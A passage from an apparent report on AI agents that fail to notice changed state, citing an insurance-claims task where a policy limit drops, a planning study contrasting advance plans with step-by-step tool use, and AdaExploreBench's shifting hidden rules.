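In another task, the agent approved insurance claims. The correct payment was the claim minus the deductible, up to the policy's current limit. If the limit fell from $1,000 to $600, the correct payment on a $900 claim with a $100 deductible fell from $800 to $600. Opus 5 looked up the limit again without a reminder and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got none. When the page showed the current policy again, Sonnet 5 got nine right and Gemini got five.

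Opus 5 may have done so much better with insurance than with the clinic because the insurance instructions told the agent to use the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that the policy might change. The clinic instructions gave no such hint. The samples are small, but they suggest that the wording of a task strongly affects whether an agent checks for changes.

Agents also fail to check the current state even when checking is easy. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on planning problems with complete written rules. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable problems when it wrote a whole plan in advance. When the models acted one step at a time, with tools for inspecting the current state, none solved more than 40%.

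Acting step by step should have been no harder, because an agent could fetch the full description, plan everything first and carry out the plan. But the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it. Most of their failures came from trying an action whose preconditions did not hold, which immediately ended the attempt. The experiment included older models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the best current agents may do better.

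Checking everything before each action would prevent many of these errors, but it would repeat the mistake of Dennett's robot R1D1, which ran out of time. An agent that has read 200 records and takes 50 actions would have to reread 10,000 records. It needs a way to choose the few records that are likely to have changed and would matter if they had. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested a similar ability by changing the hidden rules of an environment while agents worked in it, and found that current agents were still limited in deciding what to explore and in revising their earlier conclusions.
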